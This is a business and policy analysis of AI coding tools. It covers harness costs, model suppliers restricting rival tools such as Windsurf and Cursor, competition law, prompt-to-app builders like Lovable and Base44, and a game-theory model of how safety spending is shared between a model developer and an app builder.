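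In Liu and Han's tests, moving Opus 5.5 from Claude Code to OpenCode saved about 7 percent per attempt. The largest saving they found from changing the harness was about 75 percent, for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Changing the model can save more. On CursorBench, moving from Fable 5 at its maximum setting to Composer 2.5 cuts the cost per task by 97 percent but lowers the score by almost 10 points. Moving from Opus 4.8 instead cuts the cost by 93 percent and lowers the score by less than a point. The saving therefore depends heavily on how expensive the old model was, and a company that was using the strongest model for everything can save the most.

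Liu and Han's results allow a rough comparison between Claude Code and an open-source harness running an open-weight model. On the 45 hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost 42 cents per attempt and solved 36 or 37. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode cost 0.41 yuan (about 6 cents) per attempt, about 86 percent less, and solved 27, at least nine fewer. The cost comparison is only approximate because Liu and Han intend their figures for comparing harnesses on the same model.

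Those failures can easily cost the company more than it saves on tokens. It saves 36 cents per attempt but gets one extra failure in every five attempts, so it comes out ahead only if each extra failure costs less than $1.80, which is less than two minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

Cheaper models seem to compete better with expensive ones on routine work than on hard tasks. Kimi K3, which is open-weight, solved 97.5 percent of Dan and colleagues' 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra did in Codex. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 88.2 percent, well below Opus 5's 98.0 percent. A company could save a lot by giving routine jobs to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one, provided it can tell in advance which jobs are routine.

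The savings described in Constantin's article suggest that value is not moving to companies that sell a harness, since their customers are replacing it with a free one. Constantin nevertheless concludes that value is moving from the model to the software around it.

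## Cases of model suppliers cutting off coding tools owned by rivals

A free harness can often replace a paid one, but both need a model. Anthropic restricted the editor Windsurf's access to its models in 2025 while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, and OpenAI gave notice to Cursor in 2026 after SpaceX bought it. Between those two events, Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using their plans in other companies' harnesses. A provider might do any of this to weaken a competitor or to stop one from copying its model, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

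### Windsurf, 2025

Windsurf was an independent company in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy it for a reported $3 billion. Windsurf bought access to Claude models directly from Anthropic. Windsurf and Anthropic never published their contract, so outsiders don't know which term Anthropic relied on when it cut back Windsurf's access.

On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic had also left Windsurf out of the Claude 4 release in May.

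Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons that week. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because Claude Code had just become generally available and Windsurf's disappointed users might switch to it.

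Windsurf's free users lost all access to Claude. Paying users kept some access through capacity Windsurf bought from other hosts, but needed their own API keys to use Claude 4. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to encourage people to switch.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. Its exclusive right to negotiate expired in July, reportedly after a disagreement over whether Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology, would also get rights to Windsurf's. Google then hired Mohan and some of the research staff, and paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Three days later, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the editor, the brand and a business with $82 million of annualised revenue. When it announced the deal, Cognition said Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again.

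Windsurf's prospective owner seems to have mattered more than a shortage of capacity, which probably would not have ended in the same week as OpenAI's bid. Google paid about four-fifths of OpenAI's price without getting the product or its customers, which suggests that much of the value lay elsewhere.

### Claude subscriptions in outside harnesses, 2026

The next dispute affected tools that no rival model provider owned. OpenCode, an open-source terminal agent, let people log in with a Claude subscription, which can include far more usage than the same money would buy through the API.

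Anthropic's consumer terms required an API key for automated access from outside its own apps. Some harnesses got around this by disguising their requests as Claude Code's. Anthropic began blocking these requests on 9 January 2026, without warning. In February it spelled out in its documentation that subscription logins were only for Claude Code and its other apps. In April it gave subscribers about a day's notice that their plans would no longer cover use through OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, or other outside harnesses. They could still pay for that use separately.

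Anthropic said the disguised requests made faults hard to diagnose, and that it had not designed its plans for the way people used these tools. The second reason is partly convincing, because a flat-price plan depends on having many subscribers who use it lightly. But Anthropic already had weekly limits, so a subscriber who reached the limit in OpenCode should not have cost it much more than one who reached it in Claude Code.

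The change gave Claude Code a large price advantage. The heavy user in the section on company accounts needed $157 of tokens a month. If Anthropic's $100 plan covers that much use, that user would pay $57 more a month to run the same model in OpenCode, even though OpenCode itself is free. Anthropic still offered tokens to OpenCode's users at the ordinary price, so this was closer to a margin squeeze than a refusal of supply.

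Some users' accounts were automatically banned during the January change, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans. Its rival OpenAI took the opposite approach and let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode, which gave users another way to pay a flat price, though with a different model.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Cursor's sale to SpaceX began as a joint project. The American Bazaar reported that in April 2026, Cursor gave SpaceX the right either to buy it later that year for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together. Because SpaceX would have owed $10 billion anyway, buying Cursor cost it $50 billion more than not buying.

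SpaceX decided to use its option to buy Cursor in June, days after its shares began trading, and paid entirely in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's products. SpaceX's shares had risen from $135 to more than $200 by the time it decided to buy, which made the purchase cheaper for its existing shareholders. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* calculates that the $60 billion price was about 5 percent of SpaceX's value when the companies announced the option and about 2 percent when SpaceX used it.

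Sacra estimates Cursor's annualised revenue at $4 billion, so the price was 15 times revenue. It also estimates Cursor's gross margin at about −20 percent. If that is right, Cursor was spending roughly $1.20 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue, a loss of about $800 million a year before paying staff. This fits the contract renewals described earlier, in which Cursor asked for several times the old price.

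The $60 billion deal is poor evidence that an independent harness makes money. According to Sacra, xAI wanted Cursor's records of developers' edits and accepted completions to train a competitive coding model. Cursor got computing capacity and an owner that could pay for its growth.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Until then, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but receive no new ones.

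OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel a contract if the other is bought. The clause gave OpenAI limited time to act. OpenAI said the 76 days between the notice and the proposed shutoff were the most notice the contract provided. The proposed shutoff date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests that the contract had a 90-day window.

OpenAI's stated reasons mostly concerned Elon Musk's other companies. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said that more capable models brought "a new level of accountability", and that it had to make sure customers used its forthcoming Astra model within its terms.

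The withdrawal also stood to benefit OpenAI's Codex. IDC argues that it would remove one of the leading rival harnesses with direct access to OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI was willing to give up revenue from Cursor for this reason. IDC also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of its users' traffic. Many developers on social media doubted this. The figure could be accurate and still understate OpenAI's importance, because traffic may include huge numbers of short code completions, which Cursor's own small models can handle. A customer who sends an OpenAI model only one difficult job a day might care a lot about that job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed,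 because Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5 on every plan.

### What users stood to lose

OpenAI said on a help page that developers could keep using its models in Cursor by adding their own API key, connecting through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure, or installing the Codex extension, which runs OpenAI's agent inside Cursor's editor.

These workarounds covered less than the original service. A developer's own API key would work for chat and the local agent, but not for code completion, automatic model selection, cloud agents, scheduled jobs or Cursor's terminal agent. A team that relied on cloud agents would have had to switch models or products. Billing would also have changed, since a ChatGPT subscription doesn't cover API use.

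OpenAI did not go through with the shutoff. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, as Constantin reported, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The agreement will give more developers and businesses access to Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

Cursor's users therefore kept the older OpenAI models throughout. Their main losses were probably a delay in getting Astra through Cursor's own service and the effort some teams spent preparing for a shutoff that didn't happen. Nobody can use the episode to measure how many customers a coding tool loses when a supplier leaves. It may still have influenced purchases, because a company signing an annual contract in September had to assume that OpenAI's models would disappear in November.

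The new agreement also strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. 송 (2026), in the Korean news site Wikitree, describes better defences against copying as a condition of the deal and reports that the success rate of attempts to extract a model's reasoning fell from 54.0 to 0.2 percent.

### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, which SpaceX owned, although it had refused to supply a tool that OpenAI was about to own. After OpenAI's notice, Tom Brown, a founder of Anthropic and its head of computing, called Cursor a trusted partner and promised it more capacity for Claude models.

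IDC suggests that Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computers explains the difference. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month. Sacra's figures imply that Cursor's direct costs ran at about $4.8 billion a year, or $400 million a month, and only part of that can have been spent on Claude. Anthropic was also buying expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, which made it a bad time to lose a large supplier.

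SpaceX also had reason to be careful, because Anthropic would pay it about $37 billion a year at the maximum rate, roughly nine times Cursor's annualised revenue. SpaceX would risk that income if it used Cursor to copy Claude and Anthropic found out. Each company can hurt the other, which probably does more than goodwill to keep Claude in Cursor. But the arrangement depends on Anthropic staying short of computing capacity, which Cursor's customers can't control.

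A simpler explanation may also be partly true. If OpenAI really had only 5 percent of the traffic, Anthropic had more sales to lose than OpenAI did by leaving Cursor. Cursor was an important outlet for Claude, and some investors believed it was one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025.

### Distillation as a reason to refuse supply

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and coding tools are a good source of those outputs. When a developer asks for a login page, the tool has access to the request, the relevant files, every tool call the model makes, the test results and whether the developer keeps the changes. Each session can become a training example of how to complete a real task, with evidence of whether the work succeeded. IDC considers this record especially valuable because it is organised and covers so many kinds of software work.

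Model providers have few other ways to protect themselves. Copyright probably doesn't cover most text that a model writes, so a provider relies mainly on its contract, which usually forbids customers from training competing models on the outputs. Breaches are hard to prove because the training happens on the customer's computers. By the time a provider has proof, the rival model may already be on sale.

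Musk's admission made OpenAI's concern about SpaceX more than theoretical. SpaceX, the buyer, had also been training a model jointly with Cursor for months, and has since said that Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Records of sessions that used other companies' models would contain those models' outputs. That doesn't show that SpaceX trained on those outputs, but a supplier could reasonably ask for stronger guarantees.

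The December agreement is the best evidence that OpenAI meant what it said. Codex and Grok Build were still competitors on 2 December, and OpenAI could have kept its models out of Cursor permanently. It restored them after the two companies had agreed on protections and made what OpenAI called "important technical progress". A supplier that only wanted to weaken Cursor would have had less reason to do this.

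It is less clear how much the new protections achieve. Current models typically reason at length before they answer, and providers hide most of this text because it is useful for training. A fall in successful extraction from 54.0 to 0.2 percent would protect the hidden reasoning well. But a harness needs the tool calls and the finished code to work, so SpaceX will still handle plenty of useful material. Only the contract and OpenAI's ability to check compliance can prevent SpaceX from training on that material.

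### The case for foreclosure

Several details fit foreclosure better. OpenAI said developers could keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys, although the outputs would still appear inside software that SpaceX owned. IDC notes that separate API accounts would give OpenAI a direct contract with each developer and make misuse easier to trace, so the change would have offered some protection. It would also have made Cursor's own service worse and given users a reason to try Codex.

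Letting developers use their own keys made withdrawal cheaper for OpenAI as well. In the earlier example, a supplier that earned $40 on a job sold through a rival tool and $60 on a direct sale had to win over more than two-thirds of the lost jobs to come out ahead. If 40 of every 100 jobs instead come back through developers' own keys and still earn $40 each, the supplier breaks even when another 40 move to its own product, even if the last 20 go to a competitor.

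The sums at stake were probably modest. If OpenAI supplied about 5 percent of Cursor's direct costs, its sales to Cursor were about $240 million a year. Traffic is only a rough guide to cost, but even several times that amount would be small compared with what OpenAI might lose if Grok caught up with its best models. Cutting off a rival also works poorly when the rival has other good suppliers, and Cursor had Anthropic, Google and its own models.

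Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by distillation alone. In the Windsurf case, it objected to OpenAI as an owner, and Kaplan spoke about future partnerships and scarce capacity. The limits on subscriptions did little to prevent copying, since anyone could still buy the same outputs through the API. They mainly protected Anthropic's pricing and steered subscribers to Claude Code.

Providers can also block only a competitor's own use of their models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own API account, accusing its staff of breaking the rule against using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In January 2026, xAI employees reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor while other customers kept it. Under such blocks, the owner of a coding tool can still learn from its customers' sessions.

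Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. At the third quarter's pace, that would be $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Customers can break the rules in ways other than distillation, so the figure doesn't measure how much distillation occurs. But it shows that enforcement is difficult. It also weakens the claim that a provider protects its model by cutting off one well-known customer, such as a coding tool with a public contract, because a company that wants to copy the model can open accounts under other names.

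Fear of distillation seems a good explanation for OpenAI's notice to SpaceX, even though OpenAI also stood to gain from it. Commercial rivalry explains more of Anthropic's conduct towards Windsurf and outside harnesses. The motive may matter little to a toolmaker. In both Windsurf's case and Cursor's, the trouble began when a model company set out to buy the tool, so a toolmaker that sells itself to one model company risks losing access to the others' models. Suppliers don't always cut off a rival's tool, however. GitHub Copilot still offers Claude, although its owner, Microsoft, develops its own models.

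### What competition law could require

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. A company with monopoly power can break the Sherman Act by refusing to deal with a rival, but the courts have kept this exception narrow. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It lost the case because it had given up short-term profit to hurt its competitor. In Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court described Aspen Skiing as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

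Windsurf or Cursor would have had trouble showing that its supplier was a monopolist. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar shares of Ramp's business customers, and open-weight models were also available. Truell's 5 percent figure would have made a case harder still, since a company can't easily argue that it depends on a supplier that handles so little of its traffic. The maker of an independent harness would also struggle with a complaint about subscription prices, because under the linkLine decision of 2009, a margin squeeze is not unlawful in itself if the supplier has no duty to deal and its retail price covers its costs.

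European law is stricter with dominant companies. In Commercial Solvents (1974), the EU's highest court ruled against a raw-material maker that had stopped supplying a drug company after deciding to make the drug itself. A model provider that launches a coding tool and then cuts off an independent one is in a similar position. European courts also treat a margin squeeze as a separate offence, so a complaint about subscriptions would have a better chance in Europe.

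In most refusal cases, the customer must show that the input is indispensable, but in 2025 the court relaxed this requirement in a case about Google's Android Auto, software that puts phone apps on a car's screen. It held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by shutting out an app, even if the app could survive without the platform. The company can defend itself by showing that access would endanger the platform's security. Providers sell API access to outsiders, so a toolmaker could try the same argument. The provider would probably answer that it was preventing distillation. But the toolmaker would first have to prove that the provider is dominant, which is doubtful in this market.

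Merger control would not have solved Cursor's problem either, because an authority reviewing the purchase could not have ordered OpenAI, which was not part of the merger, to keep supplying Cursor. Such an authority can make the buyer promise to keep supplying competitors or to keep their data separate. It could have asked SpaceX to keep records of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models away from the Grok team, which would have met part of OpenAI's concern.

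### The EU's switching rules

Since September 2025, switching rules in the EU's Data Act have made it easier for customers to leave cloud services. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must then normally help the customer complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching. It isn't settled whether the Act covers access to a model sold through an API.

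Even if it does, the Act would not have helped Cursor. Constantin points out that the rules protect customers when they choose to leave a provider, but not when the provider drops them. The rules could help a business move its data out of a hosted coding tool after the tool loses access to a model.

SpaceX doesn't appear to have challenged OpenAI's notice before a court or competition authority, and the December agreement removed most of its reason to do so. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in May 2026, was about how OpenAI had changed since he helped found it. xAI's August 2025 antitrust suit against OpenAI and Apple was about ChatGPT's place on the iPhone.

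A full competition case can take years, while a model may be out of date in six months. Authorities can act faster by ordering temporary measures. In December 2025, while investigating Meta, Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. A toolmaker would still need strong early evidence to get such an order.

A toolmaker large enough to negotiate its contract can get more dependable protection that way. Longer notice would give it time to move customers to other models, and a right to future models would prevent the supplier from offering it only old ones. It could also ask the supplier to give up the right to cancel if the toolmaker is sold, perhaps in return for audits of how the toolmaker stores and uses the model's outputs. The supplier would probably charge for these promises, and a small toolmaker that buys at list price is unlikely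 to get them.

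## Cases of model providers entering the market for prompt-to-app builders

A prompt-to-app builder can lose access to a supplier's models, as Windsurf did, but the supplier can't take away its business of running customers' finished applications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have added app-building features to their own products rather than cut builders off. These features are a greater threat to builders whose business is mostly writing code.

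### What a builder supplies besides code

Suppose the owner of a small gym asks Lovable for a website where members can book classes. A model can write the code in minutes, but the site also needs hosting (a computer that is always online) and a domain (an address for members to type). It needs a database for the bookings, accounts so that members see only their own, and a way to take payments. Months later, someone has to add a waiting list or fix something that has stopped working.

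Other companies have sold each of these services for years. The builder sets them all up from one conversation, so the owner doesn't have to open five accounts and connect them.

| Part | Can a model provider match it? | What the gym must do to move |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, its model already writes it | Copy the files |
| Hosting | Yes, with its own or rented servers | Set up the site again |
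| Domain | Yes, through a reseller | Change a few settings, if it owns the name |
| Payments | Yes, by connecting a payment company | Reconnect its payment account |
| Database | The software, but not the gym's records | Copy every record and pause bookings meanwhile |
| User accounts | The software, but not the members | Move the logins or ask members for new passwords |
| Maintenance | Yes, with a capable agent | Let a new agent learn the code |

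Moving the records and the members is the costly part. If the gym has 400 members who each pay $30 a month, and 10 percent quit when asked to set a new password, it loses $1,200 a month. A builder's subscription might cost $25, so the gym would accept a large price rise before leaving.

This protection covers only applications that people use, since the owner of an abandoned prototype can rebuild it elsewhere from one prompt. Journal du Net's *L'objectif de Lovable est de devenir le cofondateur de votre start-up* (2026) reports that Lovable claims 50 million projects, and *Lovable* (Stan, 2026) cites the company's figure of 720 million monthly visits to applications built on it. That averages about 14 monthly visits per project, and a few busy sites probably receive most of them. Switching costs therefore seem to protect only a small fraction of Lovable's projects, though perhaps a much larger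 share of its revenue.

### Taking the code and the data elsewhere

All five of the main builders let customers take their code, but a copy of the code doesn't include the database.

| Builder | Code | Data and logins |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | GitHub, on every plan | In Lovable's built-in database or the customer's own account at Supabase, a database host |
| v0 | GitHub, on every plan | Usually in a separate account with a database host |
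| Replit | Download or GitHub | In a standard database that ordinary tools can copy |
| Bolt | Download or GitHub | In Bolt's database or the customer's Supabase account |
| Base44 | GitHub, from the $40 plan | On Base44's servers, which the exported code still calls |

According to Constantin, Lovable's Fabian Hedin says that users own what they build and can run it themselves. Customers who have the database in their own account can do this fairly easily, because the records stay where they are. Base44's customers have more work, because someone has to replace the parts of the application that depend on Base44's servers. This might take a programmer a few days, and a gym owner may not know it is necessary until the exported site fails to work on its own.

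### What the model providers have released

The main releases were these:

- **June 2024:** Anthropic introduced artifacts, small web pages and programs that run beside a conversation with Claude.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI added Canvas to ChatGPT, an editing window that could run simple web pages a few months later.
- **April 2025:** Google previewed Firebase Studio, which builds an application from a prompt and publishes it on Google's hosting.
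- **July 2025:** Anthropic offered artifacts that can themselves call Claude. Google released Opal, an experimental tool for making small AI applications.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI opened ChatGPT to applications made by outside developers.
- **March 2026:** Google added a database and user accounts to the app builder in AI Studio, its website for developers.
- **8 October 2026:** Anthropic released Claude Dashboards in beta and put Claude Design, a tool for mock-ups and prototypes, on every plan.
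- **24 November 2026:** Anthropic began to let users turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps, also in beta.

Google comes closest to supplying everything the gym needs, because it already sold hosting, databases and user accounts to programmers and only had to let its agent set them up. Google's releases show that a large model provider can match the technical side of a builder within about a year of deciding to.

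Anthropic has concentrated on smaller tools. Its *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) is about artifacts that people open every day on their own computers, which would suit a personal budget tracker better than a public booking site. Anthropic's *Netlify Enterprise* page directs customers whose applications need full hosting to Netlify, an outside company. By early December 2026 Anthropic also listed a developer product named Claude Ship. "Shipping" software means releasing it, so the name may mean that Anthropic is moving into this part of the business too.

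The maker of an artifact doesn't pay for visitors' AI use, an advantage that an independent builder can't easily match. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (2025), a visitor who uses a shared artifact's AI features draws on their own Claude plan. If the gym owner adds a chatbot to a site made with Lovable, the owner pays for every visitor's tokens. However, each visitor to the artifact needs a Claude account, so the arrangement works well for a tool shared among colleagues but badly for a gym's customers.

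OpenAI's October 2025 release is more of an opportunity for app builders than a threat. Developers whose applications appear in ChatGPT still have to host them, and app builders can sell that hosting.

Anthropic makes Claude Design available even to free users (*Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude*, 2026). v0 probably has the most to lose because it is also aimed at designers, and Apple's closest competitors gained no demand when Apple entered their markets.

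### What happened to the builders

Lovable's annualised revenue kept growing, from about $200 million in the second half of 2025 to more than $500 million in June 2026 and $600 million in September. It had 146 employees in June, according to Stan. All of these are the company's own figures. Lovable added roughly $30 million a month both before and after June, but its monthly growth rate fell from around 9 percent to around 5 percent. Rounding and the company's larger size could account for part of the slowdown.

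Investors don't seem to have been worried. Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Lovable's August valuation was double its December one. The August valuation was 22 times September's annualised revenue, compared with about 15 times for Cursor. Menlo Ventures, one of the two lead investors, also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it evidently expects both Lovable and Anthropic to do well or wants to be covered if only one does.

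Base44 grew even faster. Wix, a publicly traded company that sells website-building software, bought it in June 2025 for about $80 million plus later payments that depend on results. That November, Wix (2025) expected Base44 to reach at least $50 million of annual recurring revenue (annualised revenue from subscriptions) by the end of the year. Its recurring revenue had reached $200 million by August 2026, according to *מעל 100% תשואה בחודשיים* (חביב ולדהורן, 2026), and was near $250 million in November.

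Much of this growth depends on advertising. In November 2026, Wix lowered its forecast for free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, from a high-teens percentage of revenue to about 16 percent. EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026) attributes the cut mainly to Base44's sales and marketing. Each percentage point of Wix's revenue is roughly $22 million a year, so the cut was about $20 million to $70 million. Base44's annual recurring revenue had risen by about $50 million since August. Wix may well earn the money back, but only if the new subscribers stay.

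Base44 has also become important to its owner, Wix. Wix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $66 million higher than a year before, and Base44 probably provided more than half of the increase. The rest of Wix, which mostly helps people make ordinary websites, can't have grown much more than 5 percent. Globes' *After the upsets, Wix beats analysts on revenue and earnings* (2026) reports that Wix had laid off nearly 1,000 employees by August. Base44 was growing quickly at the time, so the layoffs are poor evidence of trouble among app builders. AI builders may be taking customers from older website products, including Wix's own.

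There is less revenue data for the other three. Replit's latest figure is from September 2025 and Bolt's, about $40 million, is from March 2025, so neither can show the effect of anything released in 2026. v0's revenue is included in Vercel's.

Lovable's web traffic fell in the summer of 2025, but its revenue then tripled within about a year. Analysts at Barclays estimated in September 2025 that visits to v0's website had fallen by 64 percent since May, and that visits had fallen since June by 40 percent at Lovable and 27 percent at Bolt. Google and Anthropic had both released app-building features that spring and summer, but many of the lost visitors had probably come out of curiosity and never paid.

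### Why the dates prove little

Comparing revenue before and after each release can't isolate the release's effect, because a new model usually improves both the model provider's products and the app builders' at about the same time. Lovable announced on its blog on 22 September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 was available in Lovable. Anthropic's own app-building features also improve with each new Claude model, so a better model could raise Lovable's revenue while also making Claude a stronger competitor.

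Anthropic's two most recent releases are also too new to judge. Lovable's September revenue figure predates both, and Base44's November figure came only a month after Dashboards.

Retention would be a better test, but the builders publish little about it. Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, said in late 2025 that the company's net revenue retention was above 100 percent, but this figure, like Anthropic's, is compatible with many customers leaving.

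Base44's count of new customers has a similar weakness, because it leaves out cancellations. Wix said in November 2025 that more than 1,000 new paying subscribers were joining every day, or about 30,000 a month. If 10 percent of subscribers cancelled each month, the total would stop growing at 300,000, because 30,000 would then leave each month. At 5 percent, it could reach 600,000. A builder with high cancellations can keep growing for a while by spending more on advertising, so the problem may not show up in revenue until the advertising stops working.

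### A rising market and a falling share

In late 2025, Lovable had about $200 million of annualised revenue and Base44 was heading for $50 million. A year later, Lovable's revenue had tripled to $600 million, but Base44's had grown faster, to about $250 million, so Lovable's share of their combined total fell from 80 to 71 percent.

Shares of the whole market are harder to measure. Wix's management put Base44's share of AI app building above 10 percent in November 2025, according to *Story Stocks* (2025), a note from the market-news service Briefing.com. The share would depend a lot on whether Wix counted visits, subscribers or revenue. If it counted revenue, the whole market was worth no more than about $500 million a year at the time.

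None of these measures counts people who build applications in Claude or Gemini. Someone who makes a budget tracker on Claude's free plan pays nothing, and a subscriber pays the same $20 whether they build applications or write emails. The model providers could therefore take over a large part of app building without a visible change in app-building revenue, and app-builder companies would notice only that they were getting fewer new customers.

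Competition for those new customers has pushed the price of getting started towards zero. In August 2026, Replit added a Free Mode that runs on Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* that an 80 percent cut in Luna's token costs helped persuade Replit. With that cut, the same budget serves five times as many free users. Lovable made its chat free on 24 September, and Anthropic put Claude Design on its free plan two weeks later.

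Cheaper models help app builders afford to offer longer trials, but they help the model providers' free plans just as much.

### Company sales, agents and hosting

The builders have responded by selling more than prototypes. Lovable says that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use its product. Employees often found it on their own, so "use" may mean anything from one person to a whole department.

According to Constantin, these companies then come to Lovable with thousands of applications and ask what to do with them. Lovable helps them see which applications they have, decide who should build what, and control which data each application can access. Deutsche Telekom has built more than 2,000 applications on Lovable. Leaving Lovable would be much harder for such a customer than dropping Cursor would have been for the companies that threatened to do so, because those companies already had their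 own code.

Replit opened its first foreign office, in London, in September, citing growing demand from individuals, small businesses and large companies (Replit, 2026).

Builders are selling general-purpose agents too. In Missions, which Replit (2026) launched in November, a customer sets a goal, a budget and some limits, and a group of agents plans, builds and tests until it reaches the goal. In a test at Replit, the agents took two days and stayed within a $3,000 budget to build a replacement for the software that monitors the company's own applications. Another example of a goal is "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers", which is mostly sales work. Such work puts Replit in more direct competition with the model providers, and its experience of hosting applications is less of an advantage there.

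Lovable's approach starts from the applications it already hosts. *The Future of SaaS Is Apps That Agents Can Use* (MacManus, 2026) describes what Hedin calls "capabilities", parts of an application that an agent can call directly. For example, a gym owner could ask an agent to move Tuesday's class to Wednesday, and the agent would change the bookings without anyone opening the site. The records would stay with Lovable. But if the owner gives the instruction in Claude or ChatGPT, the customer interacts with the model provider every day, while Lovable only runs a service in the background.

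Hosting may be the steadier business for app builders. A booking site can run for months without calling a model, so the builder that hosts it doesn't have to share the hosting fees with a model provider. Lovable and Bolt both began by connecting customers to outside databases and added built-in ones in 2025.

Coding tools are starting to reach people who don't program. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which gives people who work with documents and spreadsheets an agent like the one in Claude Code. Someone who already uses it at work has less reason to try a separate app builder.

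### Does owning the workflow protect a builder?

In July 2026, the investor Mark Cuban argued that Lovable and Replit can survive competition from the model providers because they supply services that a model alone doesn't, and because each customer's data builds up on the platform (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Cuban*). Cuban owns part of Lovable, so he stands to gain if other people agree.

Founders can now register a company and set up payments inside Lovable, which presents itself as an "AI cofounder" that takes on more and more of a business. Payments probably keep customers better than company registration does, because a founder registers only once and could leave the next day, while payments and customer records become harder to move every month.

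Lovable's founders also stress that they serve people who can't program. According to the company's own report, they make up 80 percent of its builders. They can't easily set up hosting, a database and logins on their own, even if a model gives them perfect code.

Better models weaken this argument because an agent can do that work too. It can open the accounts, create the database and publish the site while the owner approves each step and pays. Agents also make it cheaper to leave a builder. An agent that can read the old application could recreate the database elsewhere and copy the records in an afternoon. Moving the members' passwords might still be a problem, but the gym would no longer need to hire a programmer.

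Some applications may become unnecessary. A manager who wants to know which customers are late with payments can ask an agent with access to the accounts, and may never need the dashboard that an app builder would have made.

The evidence so far supports Cuban's view more for some customers than for others. Lovable and Base44 grew quickly after Google offered nearly the same services, so matching their features was not enough to stop them. Large companies also ask for control over thousands of applications, which a better model doesn't provide on its own. But his case is weak for prototypes and personal tools, which have no members or records that would make them hard to move, and which people can already make for free in Claude. These seem to be most of what people build. A builder could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how much of its revenue comes from applications more than a year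 old.

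## Models of how competition changes spending on safety

A gym owner who builds a booking site with Lovable will notice if the page doesn't load, but probably won't notice if any visitor can read the members' records. Preventing such a flaw costs money, and Lovable and its model provider can each hope that the other will pay.

Safety spending covers two kinds of work. The first makes the foundation model safe, for example by training it to refuse requests for malware or to leave a customer's database alone while it fixes something else. Usually only the model's provider can do this work, and it benefits every product built on the model. The second secures the product and the software it builds. An app builder can scan each application before publishing it and check who can read its database, which helps only that builder's customers.

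A model developer's safety spending and an app builder's partly replace each other. The app builder has fewer errors to catch if the model already writes correct database rules, and a good scanner makes a model that makes mistakes less dangerous. How much each company spends therefore depends on how much safety work it expects the other to do.

### Two companies sharing the work

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The two players first agree on the share δ of the revenue that the generalist will get. The generalist then brings the technology to quality level a, and the specialist raises it to a final level b. Quality means performance in this paper, but the three researchers later applied the game to safety, as the example here does.

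Revenue equals b, so customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost rises with the square of what it adds:

- Generalist's profit: δb − c₀a²
- Specialist's profit: (1 − δ)b − c₁(b − a)²

The specialist moves last and keeps adding safety until the next unit would cost it more than its share of the revenue that unit adds. It therefore adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁), however much the generalist has added. Knowing this, the generalist adds δ/(2c₀). The final level of safety is the sum of the two amounts.

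If both cost factors are 1 and the companies split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875. A single owner would add 0.5 at each stage, for a total of 1, and earn 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the two companies together. Separate companies provide half as much safety because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue from it.

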